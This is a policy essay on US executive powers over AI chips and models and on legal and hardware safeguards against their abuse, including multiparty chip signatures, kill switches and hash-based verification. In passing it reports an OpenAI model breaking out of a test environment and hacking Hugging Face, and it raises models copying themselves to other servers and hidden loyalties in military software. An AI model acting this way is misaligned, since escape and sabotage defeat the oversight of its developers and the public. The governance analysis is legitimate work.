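The Commerce Department's power over chips is clearest when they are exported. The remote-access licence that took effect on 19 November was part of a broader rule on overseas data centres. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also tightened restrictions on chips for data centres in the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes. It required new licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had judged that these countries posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales got 90 days to obtain the licences.

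The rule requires data centre operators to identify their customers and whoever owns or controls those customers, to keep companies from China and other countries of concern from using these chips. The department published the rule, so companies and courts at least know what it requires. But it issued the rule as "interim final", which let it skip the usual public comment beforehand. That procedure is often reserved for emergencies. The department cited the 2018 export act as its authority.

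A newspaper in Ohio can buy chips from an American seller without an export licence. Export controls could still affect it if it rented computing time in Malaysia to escape political pressure at home, because the data centre there would need Washington's permission to buy more of the best chips. Critics in other countries are even more exposed, since they can't vote in American elections and have little influence over the Commerce Department, which issues the licences.

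At a White House news conference on 20 November, Trump threatened to bring more of this computing power home by imposing "a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centres abroad. He hadn't yet told his officials about the plan, he said. He said the companies would not be allowed to build abroad, then immediately said they could if they paid. He did not explain how the tax would work or whom it would cover, but he said his administration would stop a proposed data centre in Finland, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*.

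He said the reason was competition, and that China would otherwise "take all of them", a remark also reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). Congress would normally have to pass a new tax, so the announcement may not lead to one. If the plan succeeded, an even larger share of the world's chips would be on American soil, where a president could reach them through domestic law. Even if no tax passed, a company planning a foreign data centre might change its plans to avoid trouble.

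#### Priority orders at home

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president affect the supply of chips inside the United States. Under its first part, the government can require companies to accept federal contracts and complete them ahead of other work. It can also allocate scarce materials and services. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president can use these powers when he "deems" them necessary or appropriate for national defence. He must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government couldn't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

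Suppose the newspaper group has ordered another 2,000 chips, and the Pentagon then places a priority order for 50,000. The seller must fill the Pentagon's order first, so the group may have to wait months even though no official has blocked its order. If the group rented computing power instead, the cloud company might have to serve the government first and cut the group's time. The law requires a defence reason for a priority order, but AI has so many military uses that a president could easily find one.

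Presidents already use the act for much more than weapons. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries. Trump and Biden both used it against Covid-19. Biden later used it to support clean energy and to demand reports on large AI clusters, and Trump has since used it to support fossil fuels.

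The clearest overlap with elections involves subsidies rather than priority orders. In October 2026, just before the midterms, the administration announced $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a toss-up race, joined two cabinet secretaries at the event. Days earlier, officials had announced up to $50 million for power lines serving Virginia and West Virginia, alongside another Republican facing a serious challenge. Vice President Vance announced help for a Texas oil refinery on a trip to campaign for the state's Republican Senate candidate.

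The pipeline funding is poor evidence of how the executive would use its powers over chips. Politicians of every party like to announce popular projects before elections, and these projects matched energy policies that the administration had already set out. The announcements show that actions under a national defence law can help a campaign while staying within the law's terms. But voters elected a wave of Democrats in November, many of them helped by public anger over data centres and electricity prices. Nothing in the record shows that officials used export licences, model restrictions or priority orders to keep the president in office.

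Most of the act's powers are temporary, which is unusual for such broad powers, and they will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. They were due to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap spending bill, whose text appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended them. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it became law on 2 September. An expiry date, which the 2018 export law lacks, gives lawmakers a chance to demand changes that a president might otherwise veto.

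One such change, H.R. 7688, would let the president use priority orders only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by August. The president could meet its condition without Congress, because he declares the first two kinds of emergency himself and his own health secretary declares the third. Requiring Congress to approve any use lasting more than a few weeks would be a much stronger limit.

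### Where a new law would add power or limit it

The newspaper group's position shows how uneven the existing powers are:

| Existing power | Applies to | What it could do to the newspaper group |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export licence | Chips | Nothing to chips it buys at home, but it could limit the foreign cloud companies it rents from |
| Defense Production Act priority order | Chips and computing services | Delay new chips or reduce rented computing time |
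| Export directive on a model | Models | Take away a commercial model overnight |
| Request to delay a model's release | Models | Leave it waiting while selected partners use the newest system |

The group could keep working despite any of these if it owned 2,000 chips and had already downloaded an open-weight model. It would be most exposed if it rented all its computing power and relied on one company's closed model.

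No power in the table lets an official order the newspaper to switch off chips it already owns. Requiring a licence to operate a domestic cluster would create that power, so people who fear executive entrenchment have good reason to oppose it, even though the president already has wide discretion in other areas. A domestic registry would add less power, but permanently requiring smaller owners to register would give officials information they don't routinely have now.

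Rules for models are different, because the government has already acted without public rules. The Center for American Progress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to overrule him. Tech Policy Press describes the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a more limited attempt to fill the gap, with transparency requirements, independent audits and security tests. Either approach would write some executive power into law, but could still leave the president with less freedom than he had in June, when the government could act by private letter.

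Whether a new compute law would restrain the president depends on whether its limits also apply to existing powers. Suppose Congress let the government suspend a dangerous model for 30 days and required a judge's approval for anything longer. A president who expected to lose in court could bypass that procedure by sending another private letter under the 2018 export act. The Center for American Progress wants its safeguards to apply "regardless of the authority used", and a compute law would need a similar clause covering priority orders and export licences.

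## Legal limits on a compute regulator

If Congress passed a compute licensing law whose limits also covered the president's existing powers, those limits would matter most when a president wanted to hurt a rival quickly, for example shortly before an election.

Suppose a cloud company hosts an opposition party's AI tools, which sort voter records, draft replies to voters and guard the party's email against hackers. The company has built a cluster of 120,000 H100s and promised the party 2,000 of them for the end of the campaign. The law requires a licence for any cluster above 100,000 chips. The company applied four months before the election. The licensing office spent eleven weeks asking for more documents, then refused the licence six weeks before polling day. A similar company whose owner supports the president got its licence in the spring.

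New chips would be of little use to the party in the last two weeks, so the company has about four weeks to get its cluster running. The company would struggle to prove in that time that the president ordered the refusal, and good rules would not require it to prove this.

### Rules that help before polling day

The published size threshold offers the fastest protection because the company can rely on it without seeking approval. The day after the refusal, it could switch on 99,000 chips and use them to serve the party with no loss to the party, though the company would lose money on its idle chips. This works only if officials can't lower the threshold at short notice. If any reduction needed a vote in Congress and took effect six months later, a president who wanted one would have to start publicly, long before the campaign.

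The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would give AI developers different duties depending on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By contrast, the White House's unpublished testing framework leaves open which models it covers, as Conner points out, so a company can't tell how to stay outside its scope.

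A statute can limit the reasons an official may give for refusing an application. Suppose the law allows only three: poor security against theft, false statements in the application, or an owner under sanctions. An official who wants to refuse a company for some other reason can't cite "the public interest", so he claims that its building is insecure. The company can answer that within days by paying for an independent inspection.

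The statute should also limit what the office can ask for, since this company's machines hold a rival party's voter data. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) would let monitoring software on chips collect limited information, such as whether a training run exceeds a threshold or snapshots of a model's weights, but never the training data. A yes-or-no answer about the threshold would reveal very little, but collecting snapshots would be a mistake here. If the party had adapted a model using its own strategy papers, a copy of the weights could give the government much of that strategy.

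If the regulator must apply the same criteria to all applicants, a company can compare its application with a competitor's. Two buildings with the same locks, guards and network defences should get the same decision. The company can't make this comparison without seeing the competitor's result, so the regulator would have to publish its decisions, with any trade secrets removed.

Written reasons stop officials from changing their justification later, because American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department's plan to add a citizenship question to the census because it found the department's stated reason "contrived". That case took more than a year, which hurt the government because it had census forms to print, whereas delay in a dispute over a compute licence hurts the company.

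A deadline after which the licence counts as granted would shift that burden. With a 60-day limit, the company would have had its licence 17 days before the refusal arrived. Under federal rules, some requests to add equipment to existing phone masts already count as granted if the local authority takes longer than 60 days. An official could still refuse on day 59, but the company would then have almost nine weeks before the election instead of six. Requests for more documents must not pause the deadline, or officials could delay it whenever they liked. The drawback is that an overworked office might let a cluster with bad security get a licence by default, and would then have to ask a court to close it.

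If the official refuses in time, the company needs prompt judicial review, because an ordinary lawsuit would outlast the campaign. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but the company normally has to show that it will probably win and that it faces harm that money can't repair later. Most of that harm falls on the party, so the law should let affected customers sue as well. It could also require a ruling within two weeks and let the company run the cluster during any appeal.

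Reporting the refusal to opposition legislators can't overturn it, but it works quickly. If the office had to send every refusal to both parties' leaders in Congress within 48 hours, the opposition could campaign on it for nearly six weeks. Current law gives the minority party a weaker tool. Any seven members of the House oversight committee can request information from a federal agency, but the courts have never settled whether those members can sue if the agency denies the request.

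A whistleblower might help most of all, but nobody can count on one. A disclosed email telling staff to hold an application "until November" could win the lawsuit and dominate the news for a week. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends letting whistleblowers in national security work talk to Congress, which would matter if the office had classified its reasons. Laws against retaliation usually compensate people long after they have lost their jobs, so a safe, immediate way to reach legislators of both parties would probably do more than those laws to bring the email out before the vote.

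### Rules that come too late

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, would interview staff, collect records and perhaps publish findings months later. US inspectors general can report a flagrant abuse sooner, and the head of the agency must then send the report to Congress within seven days. However, they can't order the agency to grant anything, and presidents can remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Eight months later, a judge found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

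Forethought would also strengthen the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The president can't fire its head, so its auditors are better placed to examine a hostile administration. Their audit would still finish after polling day, but it could protect the company at the next election, particularly if it compared how the compute regulator treated similar applicants with different politics.

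A licensing law that expires after five years does nothing for a company that can wait only four weeks, but it would help a great deal if each refusal of a licence expired after 21 days unless a judge upheld it. It also matters who can extend the expiry date. Under a 1976 law, national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

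Congress could go further and require the office to get a judge's approval to refuse any licence in the three months before a federal election. Few companies build clusters of 100,000 chips, so this would affect only a handful of applications.

### An agency whose members the president can fire

These rules work only if officials at the regulator are willing to apply them. Congress used to encourage this by putting a regulator under several commissioners whom the president could remove only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. Members of the Atomic Energy Commission had this protection, but the heads of a new US compute agency almost certainly wouldn't.

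In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the FTC's statute. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the administration told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the firing 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners like her.

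The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). An agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules for private companies, decides cases against them or sues them, and a compute regulator would regularly do at least one of these.

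The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, upholding its governors' removal protections in *Trump v. Cook* and citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A compute agency founded in 2027 could not claim the same exception on historical grounds.

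In the election case, the president could tell the commissioners to refuse the licence and could fire any who objected that same afternoon. Those fired would be unlikely to get their jobs back in time. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out while it considered the case, and its final ruling came fifteen months after he fired her.

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress seems to have kept: requiring a quorum, requiring more than a simple majority for decisions, setting procedures, and requiring Senate confirmation of commissioners. On a commission balanced between the parties, a high enough voting requirement means at least one opposition member must agree to a decision.

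Whether this protects the company depends on what happens when the commission can't decide. Suppose it has five members, at most three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to *refuse* a licence. If the president fires the two opposition members, the remaining three can't refuse anything, and the company gets its licence after 60 days. If the law instead required four votes to *grant* a licence, the same two firings would leave the company waiting indefinitely. A president could get around either version by nominating compliant members of the other party, though only if the Senate confirmed them. The drawback of requiring four votes to refuse is that a paralysed commission couldn't refuse a dangerous applicant either.

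Justice Neil Gorsuch raised a further problem in his separate opinion. If Congress wants to take powers back from agencies that the president now controls, the president will probably veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. An expiry date that only Congress could extend would avoid this problem, because the powers would end if Congress did nothing.

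The Court also left open whether presidents can remove the members of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. A special compute court might therefore be no safer than a commission. Ordinary federal judges serve for life and a president can't fire them, so after *Slaughter* it makes more sense to give them the hardest decisions.

### When courts have stopped presidents

Federal judges have sometimes ruled against a president's control of the economy, even in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No law authorised this, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, and he gave the mills back the same day.

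Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the most influential opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized data centres today without a statute would be in a weaker legal position than one acting with Congress's authorisation.

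In February 2026 the Supreme Court applied similar limits to an emergency law. Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs on imports from most countries. The law lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, but six justices held that this did not include the power to tax them. A president who claimed that a vaguely worded old statute let him license every large cluster in the country would face the same kind of argument.

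These precedents would restrain a president much less if Congress had passed a broad compute statute. Truman and Trump lost because Congress hadn't given them the power they claimed. A law letting the president ration chips whenever he "deems" it necessary would move him from the weakest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power to the strongest. This is a good reason for anyone worried about entrenchment to prefer no licensing law to a vague one.

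Both cases also took longer than the cloud company has before the election. The Court decided *Youngstown* 55 days after the seizure, which was exceptionally fast. A trial judge had ruled against Truman after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended that order the next day. On the same timetable, the company's first win would be suspended within a day, and its final victory would come 13 days after the election. The tariff case took about a year, during which importers paid well over $100 billion in tariffs. Within hours of losing, Trump announced new tariffs under a different law, which limits them to 15 per cent and 150 days unless Congress agrees to more.

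### Licences and free speech

The company could also argue that the refusal violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that must approve films before they are shown has to decide quickly, and that the censor has to go to court and prove that a film is unprotected. Those conditions would suit a compute licence well, but the company would first have to persuade a judge that the free-speech cases apply to a computing cluster.

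Some Supreme Court precedents favour a First Amendment challenge to compute controls. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Only a few large publishers paid it, because small users were exempt. The Court didn't need evidence that legislators had wanted to punish anyone, because singling out the press was itself objectionable. In 1988 it ruled against an Ohio city whose mayor had almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper boxes on the pavement. The newspaper could challenge the rule without first applying for a permit, since the threat of refusal might already have made it more cautious about what it printed. Both cases concerned things publishers need in order to publish, and AI chips are becoming one of them.

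A compute licence would apply to banks, hospitals and advertisers as well as publishers. Courts usually allow general business rules that affect speech only incidentally. A newspaper, for example, has to obey the fire code. A licensing law that treated everyone alike would therefore probably survive, while one that gave officials broad discretion to grant or refuse licences would be more vulnerable. An exemption for small users would protect small newspapers, but it might need careful justification if most of the companies still covered by the rule were media companies.

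It is less certain whether training or releasing a model is itself speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was expressive and that export licensing of it was a prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. The speech argument is weaker for model weights, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas but do not read a model's billions of weights that way. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

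The company's best free-speech argument may come from a case about insurers. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a New York regulator could not coerce insurers into cutting ties with the association to punish its advocacy. It would be just as unlawful for an official to hint that the company will get its licence if it drops the party as a customer. But the company would need to prove that this happened, and it might decide that losing one customer was less harmful than fighting its regulator.

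Judges also give a lot of weight to national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court ruled within a month of agreeing to hear the case, so courts can move quickly. An official with classified evidence of a security risk at the company's data centre would have a much better chance of winning in court than one who disliked the company's customer.

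### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's draft federal AI bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let a company carry on with an AI model until the government persuades a judge that it is dangerous. Under a licensing system, an office can stop a company by refusing permission, and the company then has to persuade someone that the office was wrong.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) says a judge in Washington, DC, would decide. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and it would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to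 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

Such a test would protect the party very well if officials targeted the model it used rather than its chips. The officials would have to show in court that a campaign chatbot was connected to mass casualties. They couldn't win by delaying, because the model would stay available until the judge ruled.

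The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give officials much more discretion. They introduced it days after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security could itself order a company to restrict or shut down a model in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that held out for three weeks while it fought the order in court could owe up to $420 million. An agency within the department would define the emergencies and the models covered. The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL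 TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), but the president can fire both.

Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft far too weak. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, objected that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it available might harm anyone. The evidence would also be weak, because the draft relies on outside evaluators to inspect the companies but lets the evaluators certify themselves and take payment from those companies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. The draft would also override several state laws that might otherwise fill the gap.

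The objection that court review is too slow is harder to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that officials should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. A model that is copying itself to other companies' servers may be out of reach before a judge has read the petition. Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously, especially abuse of threats, but suspects that Anthropic put its business first. Hashim sees the draft bill as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had already targeted.

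Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, and agreed that the standard for using the power must not be so high that officials could never meet it. He said Anthropic had taken the damage thresholds from California law and was open to reconsidering them. The company also promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

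Cimino added that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This reassures people who want dangerous models stopped, but a vindictive president could still repeat the June 2026 directive, even though Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model.

Mowshowitz and Cimino disagree less than they seem to. Mowshowitz would like a formal power to suspend models, with a quick way for developers to challenge a suspension, and Cimino wants fast emergency orders. A law could let an agency suspend a model on its own authority for five days, with any extension requiring a judge's approval. Officials could still abuse this power on the last weekend of a campaign. Congress could reduce the damage by barring a second suspension on the same evidence and requiring the agency to notify both parties' leaders immediately.

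Speed is a much weaker argument for letting officials refuse a cluster licence than for letting them stop a running model. A data centre takes months to build, so the regulator has time to go to court before anyone switches it on. Congress could therefore give officials a short emergency power over running models but require them to prove their case in court before denying anyone chips.

### A president who ignores the rules

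These legal limits offer little protection if the president disobeys them. Indian newspapers had twice won court cases over newsprint, but those rulings didn't protect them once Indira Gandhi declared an emergency. In Venezuela, an enlarged Supreme Court sided with the government against the broadcaster RCTV. A leader who controls the judges, the police and the legislature can refuse a company a licence with or without a reason.

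Presidents can also undo a law by not enforcing it. Days after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok ban, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that order for a year. A president could do the same for a friend who ran 300,000 chips without a licence, and the friend's competitors might have no way to challenge this in court. A compute law would need to give competitors the right to sue. Otherwise, a president could enforce the licensing threshold only against opponents.

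One reply is that many leaders want their actions to look lawful, as in the slow entrenchment that Bermeo describes, and clear rules make unlawful actions harder to disguise. Few voters would understand an argument about whether an eleven-week delay was reasonable, but most would understand that the law gave the company its licence on 4 September and the president sent police to stop it using the machines. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that citizens who disagree about much else can resist a ruler together if they agree on which actions are unacceptable. A published deadline gives them a shared standard for judging whether the government has broken the rules.

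Rules also guide people other than the president. The company's bank, electricity supplier and engineers want to know whether the cluster is legal. If it needs a signature from the licensing office, the president can stop it by doing nothing. But he can't do that if the licence is granted automatically after 60 days. To stop the cluster then, he has to order someone to break the law, and that person might refuse. In December 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

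This reply will get weaker if AI systems replace the people who might refuse. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs America's autonomous weapons, and that officials could rescind it at any time. If such rules were in a statute, a president would at least have to win a vote or break the law openly.

Legal limits are most useful early, while judges are still independent and a president still fears losing votes. They can stop an opportunist who wants to help his party through one election. A company facing a president who is willing to send the police would need protection that doesn't depend on anyone obeying the law, such as technical locks that no single office can open.

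## Dividing control of chips and access to models

One such lock would stop a large training run from starting until several people had signed for it. Each signatory would hold a secret digital key, and manufacturers would store the matching public keys in every chip before it left the factory. A developer would send the signatories a description of what it wanted to train, for how long and on which chips, and those who approved would sign it. The chips would check the signatures and would not work unless enough of them were genuine. Without those signatures, staff could not start the run even if a president ordered them to.

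Sastry and colleagues describe multiparty control of chips as distributing control of the "start switch", and think only extreme risks might justify it. They compare it to permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one person authorises it. Those locks prevent officers from using a weapon without authorisation, but an American president can order a launch alone. Multiparty control restrains a head of government only if enough of the keys are outside that person's control.

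### Three keys out of five

Suppose US law requires three of five signatures for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and these bodies hold the keys:

- the Commerce Department
- a panel of federal judges
- the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor
- METR, the nonprofit evaluator
- Britain's AI Security Institute

A run needs signatures from three of the five keyholders, and the president controls only the Commerce Department's key. He would need two keyholders outside his control to sign before he could carry out a secret run for his own purposes. He also can't block a rival's run by himself, because the other four keyholders can supply the three signatures.

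Requiring all five signatures would let any single holder stop any run, so the Commerce Department could refuse every developer the president disliked. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) addresses the same choice for an agreement under which governments sign the rules that chips must follow. In its basic design, every major state has to approve a new rule, because under majority voting the others could gang up on one of them. But a state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could then refuse to sign updates, and everyone else's chips would shut down when the old rules expired. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose letting a majority extend the existing rules.

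The three-of-five arrangement fails if one person can gain control of three keys. Suppose Congress gives METR's key to a new federal safety board whose members the president can fire. Then the top job at the GAO falls vacant, the president nominates an ally, and a friendly Senate confirms the nominee. With the key he already controlled, the president now has three, enough to approve his own runs and block everyone else's. His control would be harder to criticise than control through a single licensing office, because three institutions would appear to have reached the same decision independently.

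Controlling even one extra key makes the president much more likely to reach the three he needs. Suppose each outside holder has a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of giving in to pressure, independently of the others. If the president controls one key, he needs at least two of the four outsiders to give in, and the chance of that is about 5 per cent. If he controls two, he needs at least one of the remaining three, and the chance rises to about 27 per cent.

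American courts might reject this list of signatories. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't give executive power to the head of the GAO, because Congress can remove that person. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a judge could well see a signature on a government training run as an exercise of executive power. Signatories outside the federal government might be easier to defend, but nobody has tested this.

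Shared control can also block useful work. Suppose a developer wants to train a model that repairs security flaws in hospital software. METR and the Commerce Department sign, the judges ask for more evidence, and the other two wait for the judges. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the 2024 price used earlier, leaving 32,000 chips idle for eight weeks would cost about $62 million. Counting silence as consent after a deadline would prevent this delay, but it would also let a president's own training run proceed while the other holders were still reading the application. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists open questions including how to handle unresponsive signatories, who would choose the signatories, and how they would manage their keys.

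The signatories also see only a description of the run, which may be false. And a president who already has a strong model can run a million copies of it without another large training run. Sastry and colleagues would extend the votes to the riskiest jobs that use trained models, but a government could split those jobs into small pieces much more easily than it could split a training run.

### A switch held by one office

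Remote enforcement could stop chips that are already in use. In one design Ansari describes, engineers would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across a chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. If no newly signed permission arrived before the allowance ran out, the circuits would introduce faults and the chip would fail. A milder scheme described by RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so the newspaper group's 2,000 H100s would do the work of 20.

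The worst case for the president's opponents is a switch that lets one authority disable chips. Like the expiring certificates described earlier, it would let an official shut down the newspaper group's chips without a raid and then blame a technical fault. He could do the same to every opposition group the night before an election. Sastry and colleagues add that hackers, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, might use the mechanism to disable computing infrastructure.

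Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a chip keep running if any one of several major states has signed its licence, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. With the five key-holders above, the president could cut off the newspaper group only if the other four also refused to sign. It therefore makes sense to require three of the five signatures to start a huge training run but only one to keep existing chips on. The drawback is that a smuggler or a terrorist group would need only one careless or friendly signatory to keep its chips running.

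They would also like chips to allow a minimum amount of computation whatever the signatories decided, which they compare to a bill of rights. They would set the minimum at roughly what criminals could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips, and they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions, so it might not help the newspaper group.

Governments don't need a kill switch to catch chip smugglers, because pinging a chip to check its location leaves it running. When Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches and argued against adding them, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* pointed out that location checks didn't require one.

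### Checks that reveal only whether a rule was kept

Key-holders would need to know whether a training run matched its description. The newspaper group might have to prove that it was searching documents rather than training a frontier model, without letting inspectors read the documents.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose doing this with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The method has four steps:

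1. Devices on every cable in and out of the data centre compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to an inspector. The operator can watch that line to make sure nothing else leaks.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a sealed facility.
4. The facility reruns the work and tells the inspector whether it followed the rules.

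Random checks are efficient. If an operator falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

However, the method is meant to detect the results of hidden work as they leave the building, so it wouldn't directly stop the work. It also requires the operator to store its traffic, so the newspaper group would have to keep everything its reporters sent to the cluster. A hostile government could seize that archive in a raid. An exemption for small users would protect the reporters' sources better than any cryptography.

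The design has not yet been built, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. Other methods are further from being ready. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area that can be used to verify what the chip is running, but in April 2026 Ansari reported that this did not yet work for computation spread over many chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it, are too slow for large training runs. Electricity meters are a weak substitute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a cheating operator of Nvidia A100 chips could hide extra work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity.

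Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness. Inspectors could already visit data centres and examine cloud companies' billing records, and software location checks were almost ready. Counting a chip's operations securely and switching it off remotely still needed research. Multiparty control was "speculative", the lowest rating, because nobody had built a prototype. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a sealed box in which a supervisor processor would monitor everything an AI chip did, and likewise says no such device is available yet.

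According to one estimate Ansari cites, secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. If work began now, metering would take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so the winner of the 2028 presidential election would serve most or all of the term without that restraint.

A president would also be an unusually capable attacker, with physical access to the government's own chips and the help of its intelligence agencies. Ansari doubts that even a state could alter thousands of finished chips one by one, and worries more about someone inserting a flaw during design or manufacturing. He would accept chips that reveal tampering even if they can't prevent it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. This would help only if the president couldn't block inspections.

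### A cap on the executive's share

Other safeguards need no new hardware, because they leave chips, models or information with people the president doesn't control. For example, a law could bar the executive from directing more than 20 per cent of the country's AI compute, counting the chips it owns, rents or claims through priority orders.

Such a cap would still let the government build frontier models. If three-quarters of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in the United States, the executive could direct 2.4 million of them. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could in principle complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 hours. Most of the country's chips would remain with owners who could sell computing time to the president's critics.

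A president could get around divided control by asking a friendly company to do the work, or by using military secrecy to hide computing clusters. Auditors with security clearances could publish the government's total computing power without revealing where the chips are, but informal influence over a company is much harder to measure.

Dividing control of chips would make it harder for the government to respond to a real emergency. During a major cyberattack, the government might need half the country's chips for a month. Congress could vote to permit this for 30 days, but a president who wanted more compute would then have a reason to exaggerate emergencies.

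### Several suppliers and equal access to models

Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent projects to develop their systems, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose three companies each supply the software for a third of the army's drones. If one hid a loyalty to the president in its software, the other two-thirds of the drones would not have it. Contracts add some protection, since a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own.

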